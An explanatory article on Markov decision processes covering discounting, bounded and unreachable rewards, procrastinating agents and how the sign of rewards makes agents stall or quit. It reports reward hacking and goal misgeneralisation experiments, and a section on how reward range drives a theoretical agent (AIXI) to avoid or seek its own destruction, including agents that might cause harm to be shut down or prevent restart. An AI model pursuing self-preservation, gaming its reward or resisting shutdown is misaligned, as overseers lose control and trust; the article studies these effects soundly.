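# Bounded rewards and unreachable goals in Markov decision processes

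## What does it mean to maximise cumulative reward?

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision-maker, called the agent, observes its current situation, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new situation. The agent's task is to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Economists and ecologists use it, and it is the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

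The designer of a Markov decision process must choose the reward values. These values determine whether the total reward is bounded and whether an optimal policy exists. They can also leave the agent with no incentive to pursue the outcome the designer intended.

### The parts of the model

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is one of the options open to the agent in that state. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* r(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives for that transition. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than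 on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery runs down as it works, for example, the state must include the battery's charge.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and goes flat with probability 1 − β. If the battery goes flat, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3, compared with +1 for each can. The chapter also treats the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when the circuit that performs it is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

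Most of what follows needs only a simpler robot that makes deliveries in a corridor. It starts N steps from the depot in one direction and one step from an exit in the other. Each position's number is its distance from the depot, so the depot is 0, the robot starts at N and the exit is N + 1. At each position the robot may step towards the depot or the exit, or wait. Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1.

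The depot and the exit are *terminal states*, which means that reaching either one ends the *episode*, a single run from a start state to a terminal state. A terminal state is equivalent to one that the agent never leaves and where every later reward is zero, so the same formulas cover runs that end and runs that do not.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Always step towards the depot" and "wait for ever" are both policies. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one run. Suppose N = 4, every step (including a wait) gives a reward of −1, and arrival at the depot adds 10. A robot that walks straight to the depot receives −1, −1, −1 and then −1 + 10 = 9, for a return of 6. If it walks out of the exit instead, its return is −1.

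### Three ways to add up the rewards

"As much as possible" is still ambiguous, because there are three common ways to add up a stream of rewards that may never stop. Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards in order, T is the last step of the episode, and the figures for the corridor use N = 4.

| Objective | Formula for one run | Walk to the depot | Leave by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T | 6 | −1 |
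| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | 3.85 | −1 |
| Average per step | limit of (R₁ + … + R_h) / h as h grows | 0 | 0 |

When outcomes are random, the agent maximises the expected value of the chosen quantity, which is its probability-weighted average over all possible runs.

The undiscounted total gives rewards equal weight no matter when they arrive. It suits tasks that end, or tasks with a fixed *horizon*, meaning a set number of steps over which the agent counts rewards. With a fixed horizon, the best action in a given state can change as time runs out, because an agent with five steps left gains nothing by pursuing a reward six steps away.

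The discounted total multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. For the robot's walk that gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9, or about 3.85. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. They attribute much of the popularity of discounting to the fact that the discounted model is easier to handle mathematically than the finite-horizon one.

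The average reward per step depends only on the long run. In the corridor, the rewards are zero for ever once the episode ends, so the depot and the exit both average 0 and the objective ranks them equally. The average makes more sense for work that never ends. If the robot returned to its starting position immediately after every ending, walking to the depot each time would average 6/4 = 1.5 per step, and leaving by the exit each time would average −1.

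The choice among these objectives can change which action is best, even when the environment and rewards stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a start state that offers three actions, each leading after a delay to a constant reward per step. Rewards of 2 per step after two steps without reward, 10 after five and 11 after six reproduce their figures. An agent that counts only the next five rewards gets 6 from the first action and nothing from the other two. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second action is narrowly best. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. With γ = 0.2, the first action is best again.

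### Value and the Bellman equation

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. An *optimal policy* has at least as high a value as every other policy in every state. At least one optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, but one may not exist otherwise.

Trying out every policy would take far too long even in small problems. The way round this is due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who saw that the value of a state splits into what happens on the next step and everything after it. In words, the best achievable value of a state is the largest figure that any available action offers, when one adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted best value of the state that comes next. In symbols, with V(s) for the best achievable value of state s:

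V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and "max" means taking the best action a. Each state has its own equation, and solving the MDP means finding values that satisfy all of them.

In the corridor, one can do this by hand, working backwards from the depot with γ = 1. Terminal states have value 0. One step from the depot, the robot can get −1 + 10 = 9. Two steps away it can get −1 + 9 = 8, and three steps away 7. At the start, four steps away, it has three options. Stepping towards the depot gives −1 + 7 = 6. Waiting gives −1 + 6 = 5, because the robot uses a step and is still four steps away. Taking the exit gives −1 + 0 = −1. So V(4) = 6, the same figure as before, and the optimal policy is to walk. An agent that has the values needs to plan only one step ahead, because the value of the next state is the best cumulative reward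 it can get from there.

Real problems can rarely be solved this way, so learning agents approximate the solution. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the transition probabilities, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Backgammon has known transition probabilities and Markov states, but it has about 10²⁰ of those states, and the textbook estimates that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available at the time of writing.

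### Two ways to state a goal

A Markov decision process has no separate component for a goal, so the designer has to express the goal through rewards. The two usual ways are to give the agent a positive reward when it reaches the goal or a negative reward for every step until it does. For a robot in a maze, that means +1 on escape or −1 for each step before escape.

Discounted and undiscounted returns can favour different behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot gets 10 at the depot and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, its return is 10 whether the walk takes four steps or four thousand, so maximising return does not favour a shorter walk. The textbook sets this as an exercise in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping, maximises the undiscounted total, and sees no improvement in the robot's escapes, because every escape scores the same however slow it is. With discounting,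 a faster walk earns a higher return. At γ = 0.9, the four-step walk is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and each extra step reduces the return by a further 10%.

A penalty of 1 per step favours faster routes to the depot even without discounting, since the direct walk returns −4 and a walk with one wait returns −5. But with only this penalty, the exit would be better than the depot because it returns −1, so the corridor example also gives a reward of 10 for reaching the depot.

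Work on planning and search mostly uses costs instead of rewards and looks for the policy with the lowest total cost. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey that covers both traditions, notes that reversing the sign of the reward function converts between the two. Results about lowest-cost paths therefore carry over directly to rewards.

### Three things the word "goal" can mean

So far "the goal" has meant whatever earns the most reward, which is a mathematical fact about the reward function. People also use the word for what the designer wants, which for the corridor is parcels at the depot, and for what a trained agent ends up pursuing, which we can learn only by examining the agent. Much confusion about misbehaving agents comes from failing to separate these three meanings. DeepMind researchers make much the same distinction. Analytics India Magazine reports their terms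 as the "ideal specification" (the wishes), the "design specification" (the blueprint) and the "revealed specification" (the behaviour).

Theorems about optimal policies describe which policies score highest under a reward function, whether or not any training process finds them. Experiments on trained agents show what those agents actually pursue, which may differ from what the reward function favours. For example, a trained robot may not wait even if waiting is provably optimal under its reward function, and a robot that learned badly may wait even if waiting is not optimal.

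If the designer chooses the wrong rewards, the reward function does not match what the designer wants. The textbook's example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so may learn to capture them even if it loses the game. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as good performance on the reward that the designer wrote and poor performance on the true reward, and treats agents' failure to pursue their training objective as a separate line of research.

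That other failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game where the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

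The length of training episodes can have a similar effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields, which gave no reward, but destroyed any monster that ran into them. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When tested over 200 steps, the agent trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem.

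Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to such an agent only in the sense that its behaviour looks like competent work on some task other than the intended one. They do not claim that it has a desire or any inner representation of a goal. The same behaviour can therefore be described in more than one way. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their CoinRun agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments favoured "go right".

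Training can leave this uncorrected because it barely lowers the average score. Suppose a designer trains the delivery robot in many corridors, with the depot on the left in 99 out of 100 and on the right in the rest. A robot that always walks left scores 6 when the depot is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, where the robot walks out of the exit. It averages 5.93, while a robot that looks for the depot averages 6. A training process that may stop 0.07 short of the best score can produce either robot.

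Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem based on this reasoning. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of training situations in which the true goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour, and ε is the margin by which training may fall short of the maximum. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy is near-optimal in training but pursues the stand-in at the expense of the true goal once deployed. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, but standard training did in their gridworld experiments. Agents kept pursuing the stand-in until the two goals required different behaviour in about 10% of training levels in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third.

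Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training instead to minimise the worst expected shortfall from the optimum over all situations prevents the failure, up to the margin ε. They assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations too. The practical methods that approximate this objective mostly did better than standard training, though one did worse in the most complex environment, and they still failed when the revealing levels were rare enough.

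## When is total reward bounded, and does a best policy then exist?

Discounting puts a limit on the total reward as long as the individual rewards have a limit. Suppose no single reward exceeds R_max. The best conceivable run pays R_max at every step, for a discounted total of

S = R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + …

Multiplying the series by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − R_max, and therefore

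S = R_max / (1 − γ)

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 1/0.01 = 100, however long it runs. With γ = 0.9 the limit is 10. Likewise, if no penalty is worse than −1, no return at γ = 0.99 falls below −100. Without a limit on individual rewards, the discounted sum can grow without end. For example, if the reward doubles at every step and γ = 0.9, each term in the sum is 1.8 times the one before.

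The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls discounting a simple and elegant way to keep values finite, but warns readers to check that it suits the task. Its main side effect is to limit how far ahead the agent has reason to look. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps account for half of the maximum discounted total of 100. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this halfway point the effective horizon, and estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

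### Endless tasks without a discount

Suppose one policy earns 1 per step forever and another earns 2. Without a discount, both totals are infinite, so maximising the total gives no reason to prefer the second policy, even though it has earned more after any number of steps. Their average rewards per step differ (1 and 2), as do their discounted totals (100 and 200 when γ = 0.99).

Changing a finite number of rewards doesn't change the average reward over infinitely many steps. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out, an agent can therefore do anything for the first k steps, even if k is a million, and still match the best average. The average may also fail to exist. In one of Hutter's examples, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, so the running average swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 for ever.

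Some undiscounted tasks avoid this problem because their structure puts an upper limit on total reward. In the corridor with a step penalty, for example, no policy earns more than 6 from the start, although the total for a robot that waits forever falls towards minus infinity.

### Limiting the sum instead of each reward

A designer can also limit the total directly. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a single test that would score any agent across a huge range of environments, and a discount factor would have added a free parameter to set. They observed that geometric discounting both keeps the total finite and fixes how much more an early reward counts than a late one. They instead dropped the discount and allowed only environments in which rewards are never negative and their total never exceeds 1, so any preference for early rewards must be part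 of the rewards themselves.

If total reward is bounded without discounting, a single late reward can keep its full weight. Total reward is bounded in an environment that gives 0 for 999 steps and then 1 on the thousandth, and the agent has as much reason to pursue that reward as it would if the reward came on the first step. At γ = 0.99, the same reward would be worth about 0.00004.

The drawback is that rewards in an endless task must dwindle. At most ten steps in a run can give a reward of 0.1 or more, and at most a hundred can give 0.01 or more. A machine that does equally useful work every day forever therefore cannot receive the same positive reward each day. The designer could give it 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, but this is equivalent to discounting a constant reward with γ = 0.5.

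Legg and Hutter consider the objection that nobody can expect the rewards in a universe to stay within a limit. They reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not part of the world itself, so the limit applies to the goal system that makes the interpretation. That seems right for a designer, who sets the rewards anyway, but the rewards must still dwindle over time.

Learning theorists, who study how much experience an algorithm needs, use the same idea for episodes of a fixed length H. They usually assume that each reward is between 0 and 1/H, so the total is at most 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) follows Jiang and Agarwal (2018) in using the weaker assumption that rewards are non-negative and add up to at most 1. This allows a delivery robot to earn 1 on arrival and nothing before, which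 the standard assumption rules out because it limits each reward in a 100-step episode to 0.01.

Fixing the total reward allows a fair comparison between short and long tasks. If every step can give a reward of 1, a 1,000-step episode can give 1,000, and a learner's mistakes look worse simply because the scale is larger. Holding the total at 1 lets us test whether length itself makes learning harder. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) partly answers this question with an upper limit on regret, the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. The main term of that limit does not grow with the episode length H, apart from logarithmic factors, but the terms that matter early in learning still do. According to *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), carrying a regret bound over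 from the older per-step setting to the total-reward setting by simple rescaling multiplies it by H.

In these finite episodes, the counterpart to dwindling is that any reward an agent can collect repeatedly by going round a loop must be small enough for the repetitions to total at most 1. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a limit of 2|S|/H on such rewards, where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 10 states and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.02.

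### A limit that no policy reaches

A bound on total reward does not guarantee that any policy attains that bound. Suppose an agent may stop at any time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its only reward is 1 − 1/(t + 1) for stopping at time t. The agent gets 0.5 if it stops at t = 1, 0.75 at t = 3 and 0.99 at t = 99.

No total exceeds 1, so the problem meets Legg and Hutter's condition, but it has no optimal policy. Whenever the agent stops, it would have received more by stopping one step later, and if it waits forever, it receives 0. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because every possible total is below 1, so their average is too.

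This also breaks the usual way of deriving a policy from the values. In the corridor, an agent that knew the value of every state could choose well by looking one step ahead. Here the value at every time before stopping is 1, meaning that policies can get arbitrarily close to 1. At t = 99, stopping gives 0.99, while waiting gives nothing immediately but leads to a state with value 1. Waiting therefore looks better, at this and every other time, so an agent that looks one step ahead never stops and gets 0, the worst possible result, even though it uses the correct values.

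Discounting restores a best policy. Stopping at t is then worth γᵗ × (1 − 1/(t + 1)). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.45 at t = 1, 0.54 at t = 2, 0.547 at t = 3 and 0.525 at t = 4, so the agent should stop at t = 3. In general, waiting another step increases this value only while t + 1 is less than 1/√(1 − γ).

| γ | Best time to stop | Discounted value | Reward actually received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.547 | 0.75 |
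| 0.99 | 9 or 10 (a tie) | 0.822 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 99 or 100 (a tie) | 0.980 | 0.99 |

A more patient agent collects more reward, but only while γ stays below 1. As γ approaches 1, the best time to stop gets later without bound, and the limiting policy never stops. Hutter warns that the limit of a series of optimal policies can perform very badly.

### What guarantees a best policy

A best policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so one of them must be best, and by the theory of discounted problems, no more complicated policy beats it.

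The guarantee doesn't cover the stopping problem, which has no discount and has infinitely many states, because the reward depends on t and each time therefore needs its own state. Adding a discount or making the number of states finite would ensure that a best policy exists. For example, if the clock stops counting at 99, the largest reward is 0.99 and the agent can collect it.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a best policy exists, even with infinitely many states, if actions and observations are finite in number, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Two policies that agree for the first n steps can differ only in their later rewards, and discounting makes the total of those rewards small when n is large, so the policies have nearly equal values. Without discounting, policies that agree for a long time can have very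 different values. For example, "stop at t = 1,000" and "never stop" agree until t = 1,000, but the first has value 0.999 and the second has value 0.

Undiscounted problems need another way to make the distant future unimportant. Dufour and Genadot (2017), in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, prove that a best policy exists under a set of conditions. One condition is that the expected reward still obtainable after step n shrinks to zero uniformly across all policies as n grows. The stopping problem violates this condition because an agent that has waited a million steps can still collect almost 1.

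A best policy may also fail to exist when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent names a positive whole number n, receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and the episode ends. Naming n + 1 always earns more than naming n, so no choice is best. Discounting doesn't change this because there is only one decision.

### Agents that postpone for ever

Hutter uses the stopping problem, with the steps numbered from 1, to criticise agents designed for an infinite lifetime. His agent receives only one reward, which is (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action at step k. If the agent lives for m steps, it should wait until step m to act. The best time to act goes to infinity as m does, so the agent designed for the limiting case never acts and receives a total reward of 0.

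*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a stranger example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". For every √l consecutive days of work, an agent may take l days of holiday. The reward is 0 for a working day and 1 for a holiday. An agent that will live for 110 days does best to work for the first 10 and rest for the remaining 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn a total of only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before resting, and with an infinite lifetime it works for ever and never takes a holiday. The total reward in this example is unbounded, so postponement does not require a finite limit that the agent can approach but never reach. It arises whenever a longer delay always leads to a better outcome and the delay itself carries no penalty.

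Games with unlimited prizes have a similar effect. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head. The expected prize is infinite, but any prize the player wins is finite. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent which naively maximises its expected winnings will therefore hand back whatever it has won and pay a fee to play again. It will do this after every game, losing money each time. Limiting the prize would prevent this, but the stopping problem shows that a limit does not prevent postponement in general.

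The *procrastination paradox* comes from agent foundations, which studies idealised agents using logic and decision theory. It involves an endless line of agents, one for each time step. At least one of them must press a button, and it does not matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or refrain because it has proved that a later agent will press it. The first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it does nothing. The second agent reasons the same way about the third, and so on, so no agent ever presses the button.

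The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the flaw to the endless chain of trust, in which each agent's logical system treats the next one as sound. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem about such chains by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard" models, which are interpretations that contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, the sentence "somebody presses the button at some step" can be true even though ordinary counting never reaches that step.

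Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat the later agents as future versions of one self-modifying agent. They show that, in a model based on formal logic, naive trust in those versions lets the agent put off an important task forever.

Unlike the stopping problem, the button problem has best policies, because pressing at any time achieves the goal in full. The failure arises because waiting one more step never reduces what can still be achieved. An ordinary Markov decision process can have the same problem, even with no logic and only a handful of states. Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of 10 at the depot and nothing otherwise, with no discount. Every position before the ends has value 10, and waiting leaves the robot in a state worth 10, so waiting ties with walking. A robot that breaks ties in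 favour of waiting passes the one-step test at every moment but never reaches the depot.

### What the remedies cost

Discounting is the usual remedy, and it works for the button because pressing now is worth 1 and pressing on the next step is worth only γ. But it also makes the agent settle for less. At γ = 0.9, the agent stops the clock at 0.75 when it could have had 0.99 by waiting. Raising γ reduces this loss, but the agent's behavior still depends on a time scale that somebody had to pick, and Hutter observes that every effective horizon is too short for some task. The problem is worst for goals about the indefinite future.

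Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, geometric discounting (the γ, γ², γ³ pattern) is the only kind that never gives an agent a reason to abandon its own plan. They note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then slowly, produces this reversal. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments in which hyperbolic discounting also made a simulated planning agent procrastinate.

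A deadline is the second option. If the stopping problem closes at t = 99, the agent waits until t = 99 and takes 0.99. It has no incentive to finish early, so it can lose the whole reward if the deadline is wrong by one step. The designer also has to know the deadline in advance, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how well it is doing.

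As with any fixed horizon, the agent must also keep track of the time left. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the best policy that tracks time can earn significantly more reward than the best one that doesn't. Suppose an agent has H steps, and at each step it can stay for a reward of 1/H, or leave for a reward of 1 and get nothing afterwards. Always staying earns 1 in total, and so does leaving immediately. Staying until the last step and then leaving earns nearly 2, but the agent can do that only if it knows which step is the last.

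It is worse if the deadline moves. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always counts just the next two rewards, in a problem where the reward for acting rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. At the first step it plans to wait once and take 2/3. At the second step it can also count the 3/4, so it plans to wait once more. It keeps waiting forever and never collects a reward. Game-playing programs similarly search a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this rarely causes them trouble because most strategic games do not have rewards of this form. The agent would also avoid the problem if it predicted its own changes of mind. They show that it then takes either the 1/2 or the 2/3, because it can plan around whether it will act at the next step.

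The last remedy is to accept any policy whose value is within some margin ε of the limit, instead of requiring the best policy. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the stopping problem may stop at t = 99 or later. This keeps the original objective and loses at most 0.01. But it doesn't limit delay, so stopping after a billion steps is as acceptable as stopping after 99. The agent must also commit to a plan. If it instead waits whenever some acceptable plan begins with waiting, it will wait for ever, because there is always such a plan. The remedy also requires the limit to be finite. In the holiday problem the achievable total is infinite, so no finite total comes within ε of it.

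## Why does the sign of the reward make agents stall or quit?

An agent earns nothing after its episode ends, which is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero at every later step. This zero is easy to forget because nobody has to specify it. If all the other rewards are negative, the agent gains by ending the episode quickly, since zero is better than any reward it could get by continuing. If they are all positive, it gains by keeping the episode going.

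### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer adds the same number c to the reward on every step. A run of T steps then gains

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

or simply cT if there is no discount. If every run has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. The same is true of discounted tasks that never end, where every run gains c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can affect T, the constant gives it a reason to do so. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, a run of four steps gains 3.94 and a run that never ends gains 100.

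Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, because the implied zero stays at zero and everything else keeps its proportions.

With the corridor's original rewards (−1 per step and 10 on arrival) and no discount, walking to the depot from N steps away returns 10 − N, and leaving by the exit returns −1. The robot should still walk from 4 steps away, but it should leave from 12 steps away, where walking returns −2. The exit in effect lets the robot give up for a penalty of 1. Nobody chose that penalty, although planners sometimes set one on purpose. Discounting makes the robot quit at shorter distances. At γ = 0.9 it should leave from 9 steps away, where walking returns −1.82, because the discount shrinks the distant 10 more than it shrinks the step penalties.

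A robot starts 12 steps from the depot and receives a reward of 10 on arrival, with no discounting. Changing only the reward per step produces three different behaviors.

| Reward per step | Walk to the depot | Leave by the exit | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | minus infinity |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 22 | 1 | infinity |

The robot in the top row quits and the one in the bottom row stalls. Only the middle row favours delivery.

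A large enough arrival bonus can prevent stalling if rewards are discounted. At +1 per step, waiting for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while a robot next to the depot gets 1 plus the bonus by stepping in. The bonus must therefore exceed γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 10 is enough at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the robot will stay beside the depot for ever. Without a bonus, the robot waits at any discount factor above zero.

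Alternatively, the designer can also add c to the zero reward that the robot implicitly receives on every step after the episode ends. Every run then continues forever and its return rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of runs doesn't change.

### Reward range and self-preservation

In the theory of idealised agents, the same zero determines whether an agent avoids its own destruction. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of a fully general learner, though no computer can run it exactly. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

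AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output and no algorithm can identify them all. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on that step. "Death" here means only that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

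A model with missing probability is provably equivalent to one in which that probability leads to a death state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. A policy's value is a probability-weighted sum of rewards, and the death state adds only terms multiplied by zero, so every policy keeps its value. An agent with missing probability in its model therefore acts as if death had a reward of zero, even though the model doesn't include that reward.

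Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment and receives bounded rewards. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Certain death has value 0 in both cases. Martin and colleagues assume that some available action has a value other than 0, so with non-negative rewards that action must be worth more than 0 and the agent prefers it. With negative rewards, any action that doesn't lead to certain, immediate death is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses death.

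The theorems cover only certain death, but the same arithmetic applies to a risk of death. If survival is worth V and an action brings death with probability p, the action is worth (1 − p)V. A 50% risk of death therefore lowers a value of 10 to 5 but raises a value of −10 to −5.

Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues find this surprising because such a shift doesn't change behaviour in the standard set-up without death. They conclude that the reward range determines how strongly a universal agent is driven to preserve itself.

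AIXI must estimate how dangerous its environment is, and that estimate tends to fall over time. It can never observe its own death, so each risky step it survives counts as evidence that the world is safe. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 10% chance of death per step. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death, along the course of action it follows, goes to zero even if the true risk does not. Its estimate for other actions can stay high. For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

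It is unclear how much of this applies to real systems. Martin and colleagues call it naive to expect every agent to fit their sketch, since the agents they study are incomputable and unusually sensitive to the reward range. But an ordinary program with an explicit terminal state also has an implicit reward of zero after termination, and the corridor example requires nothing more.

They also tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that gains from its own destruction would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could become more dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct would be hard. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, add that an agent with the goal of being shut down might misbehave to get people to shut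 it down, or do serious harm to make sure nobody could turn it on again. Negative rewards create the second risk because a restart would bring them back.

### When the reward is learned from an expert

A designer who writes rewards by hand can at least see whether they are positive or negative, but in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, the formula for the reward may fix its sign before any data come in.

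In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a program called the discriminator estimates the probability D that each step, meaning a state and the action taken there, came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent receives more reward for steps that look more like the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are common.

| Discriminator's estimate D | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|
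| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 |

The rewards −log(1 − D) and log D both rise with D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. But −log(1 − D) is never negative, so even clumsy steps add to the total reward, and log D is never positive, so even near-perfect steps lower the total. Since the agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, the first formula alone gives it a reason to stall, and the second gives it a reason to quit.

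Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the stalling with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent can also go back from the middle to the start, so it can take the loop once before finishing. The discriminator never sees the expert step back, so under −log(1 − D) that step earns about 0. Write r₁ for the reward for moving from start to middle, and r₂ for the reward for moving from middle to goal. The expert's path returns r₁ + γr₂, and the path with one loop returns r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂. The expert's path is better only if

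r₁ < r₂ · (1 − γ²) / γ

At γ = 0.99 this requires r₁ to be less than about 2% of r₂, but it is actually 63%. The step from start to middle makes up half of the looping agent's four steps and half of the expert's, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = 2/3. The rewards are then r₁ = 0.69 and r₂ = 1.10. The expert's path returns 1.78 and the path with a loop returns 2.44, so the agent gets a higher return by looping than by copying the expert. With these rewards, the expert's path wins only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than the values people normally use.

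The other formula, log D, has the opposite problem. It makes the agent end episodes early in tasks where the expert succeeds by keeping going, such as walking without falling over.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), is used in a related method called AIRL and can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the agent still commonly learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. An untrained agent behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator easily tells them apart, and most of the agent's early rewards are therefore negative.

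They fix this by learning a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to zero. They add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and the discriminator compares the expert's endings with the agent's just as it compares other steps. If the learned reward after the end is rₐ per step, ending the episode adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the return. Using this formula directly made training much less stable, so they let the learning algorithm build up the value step by step.

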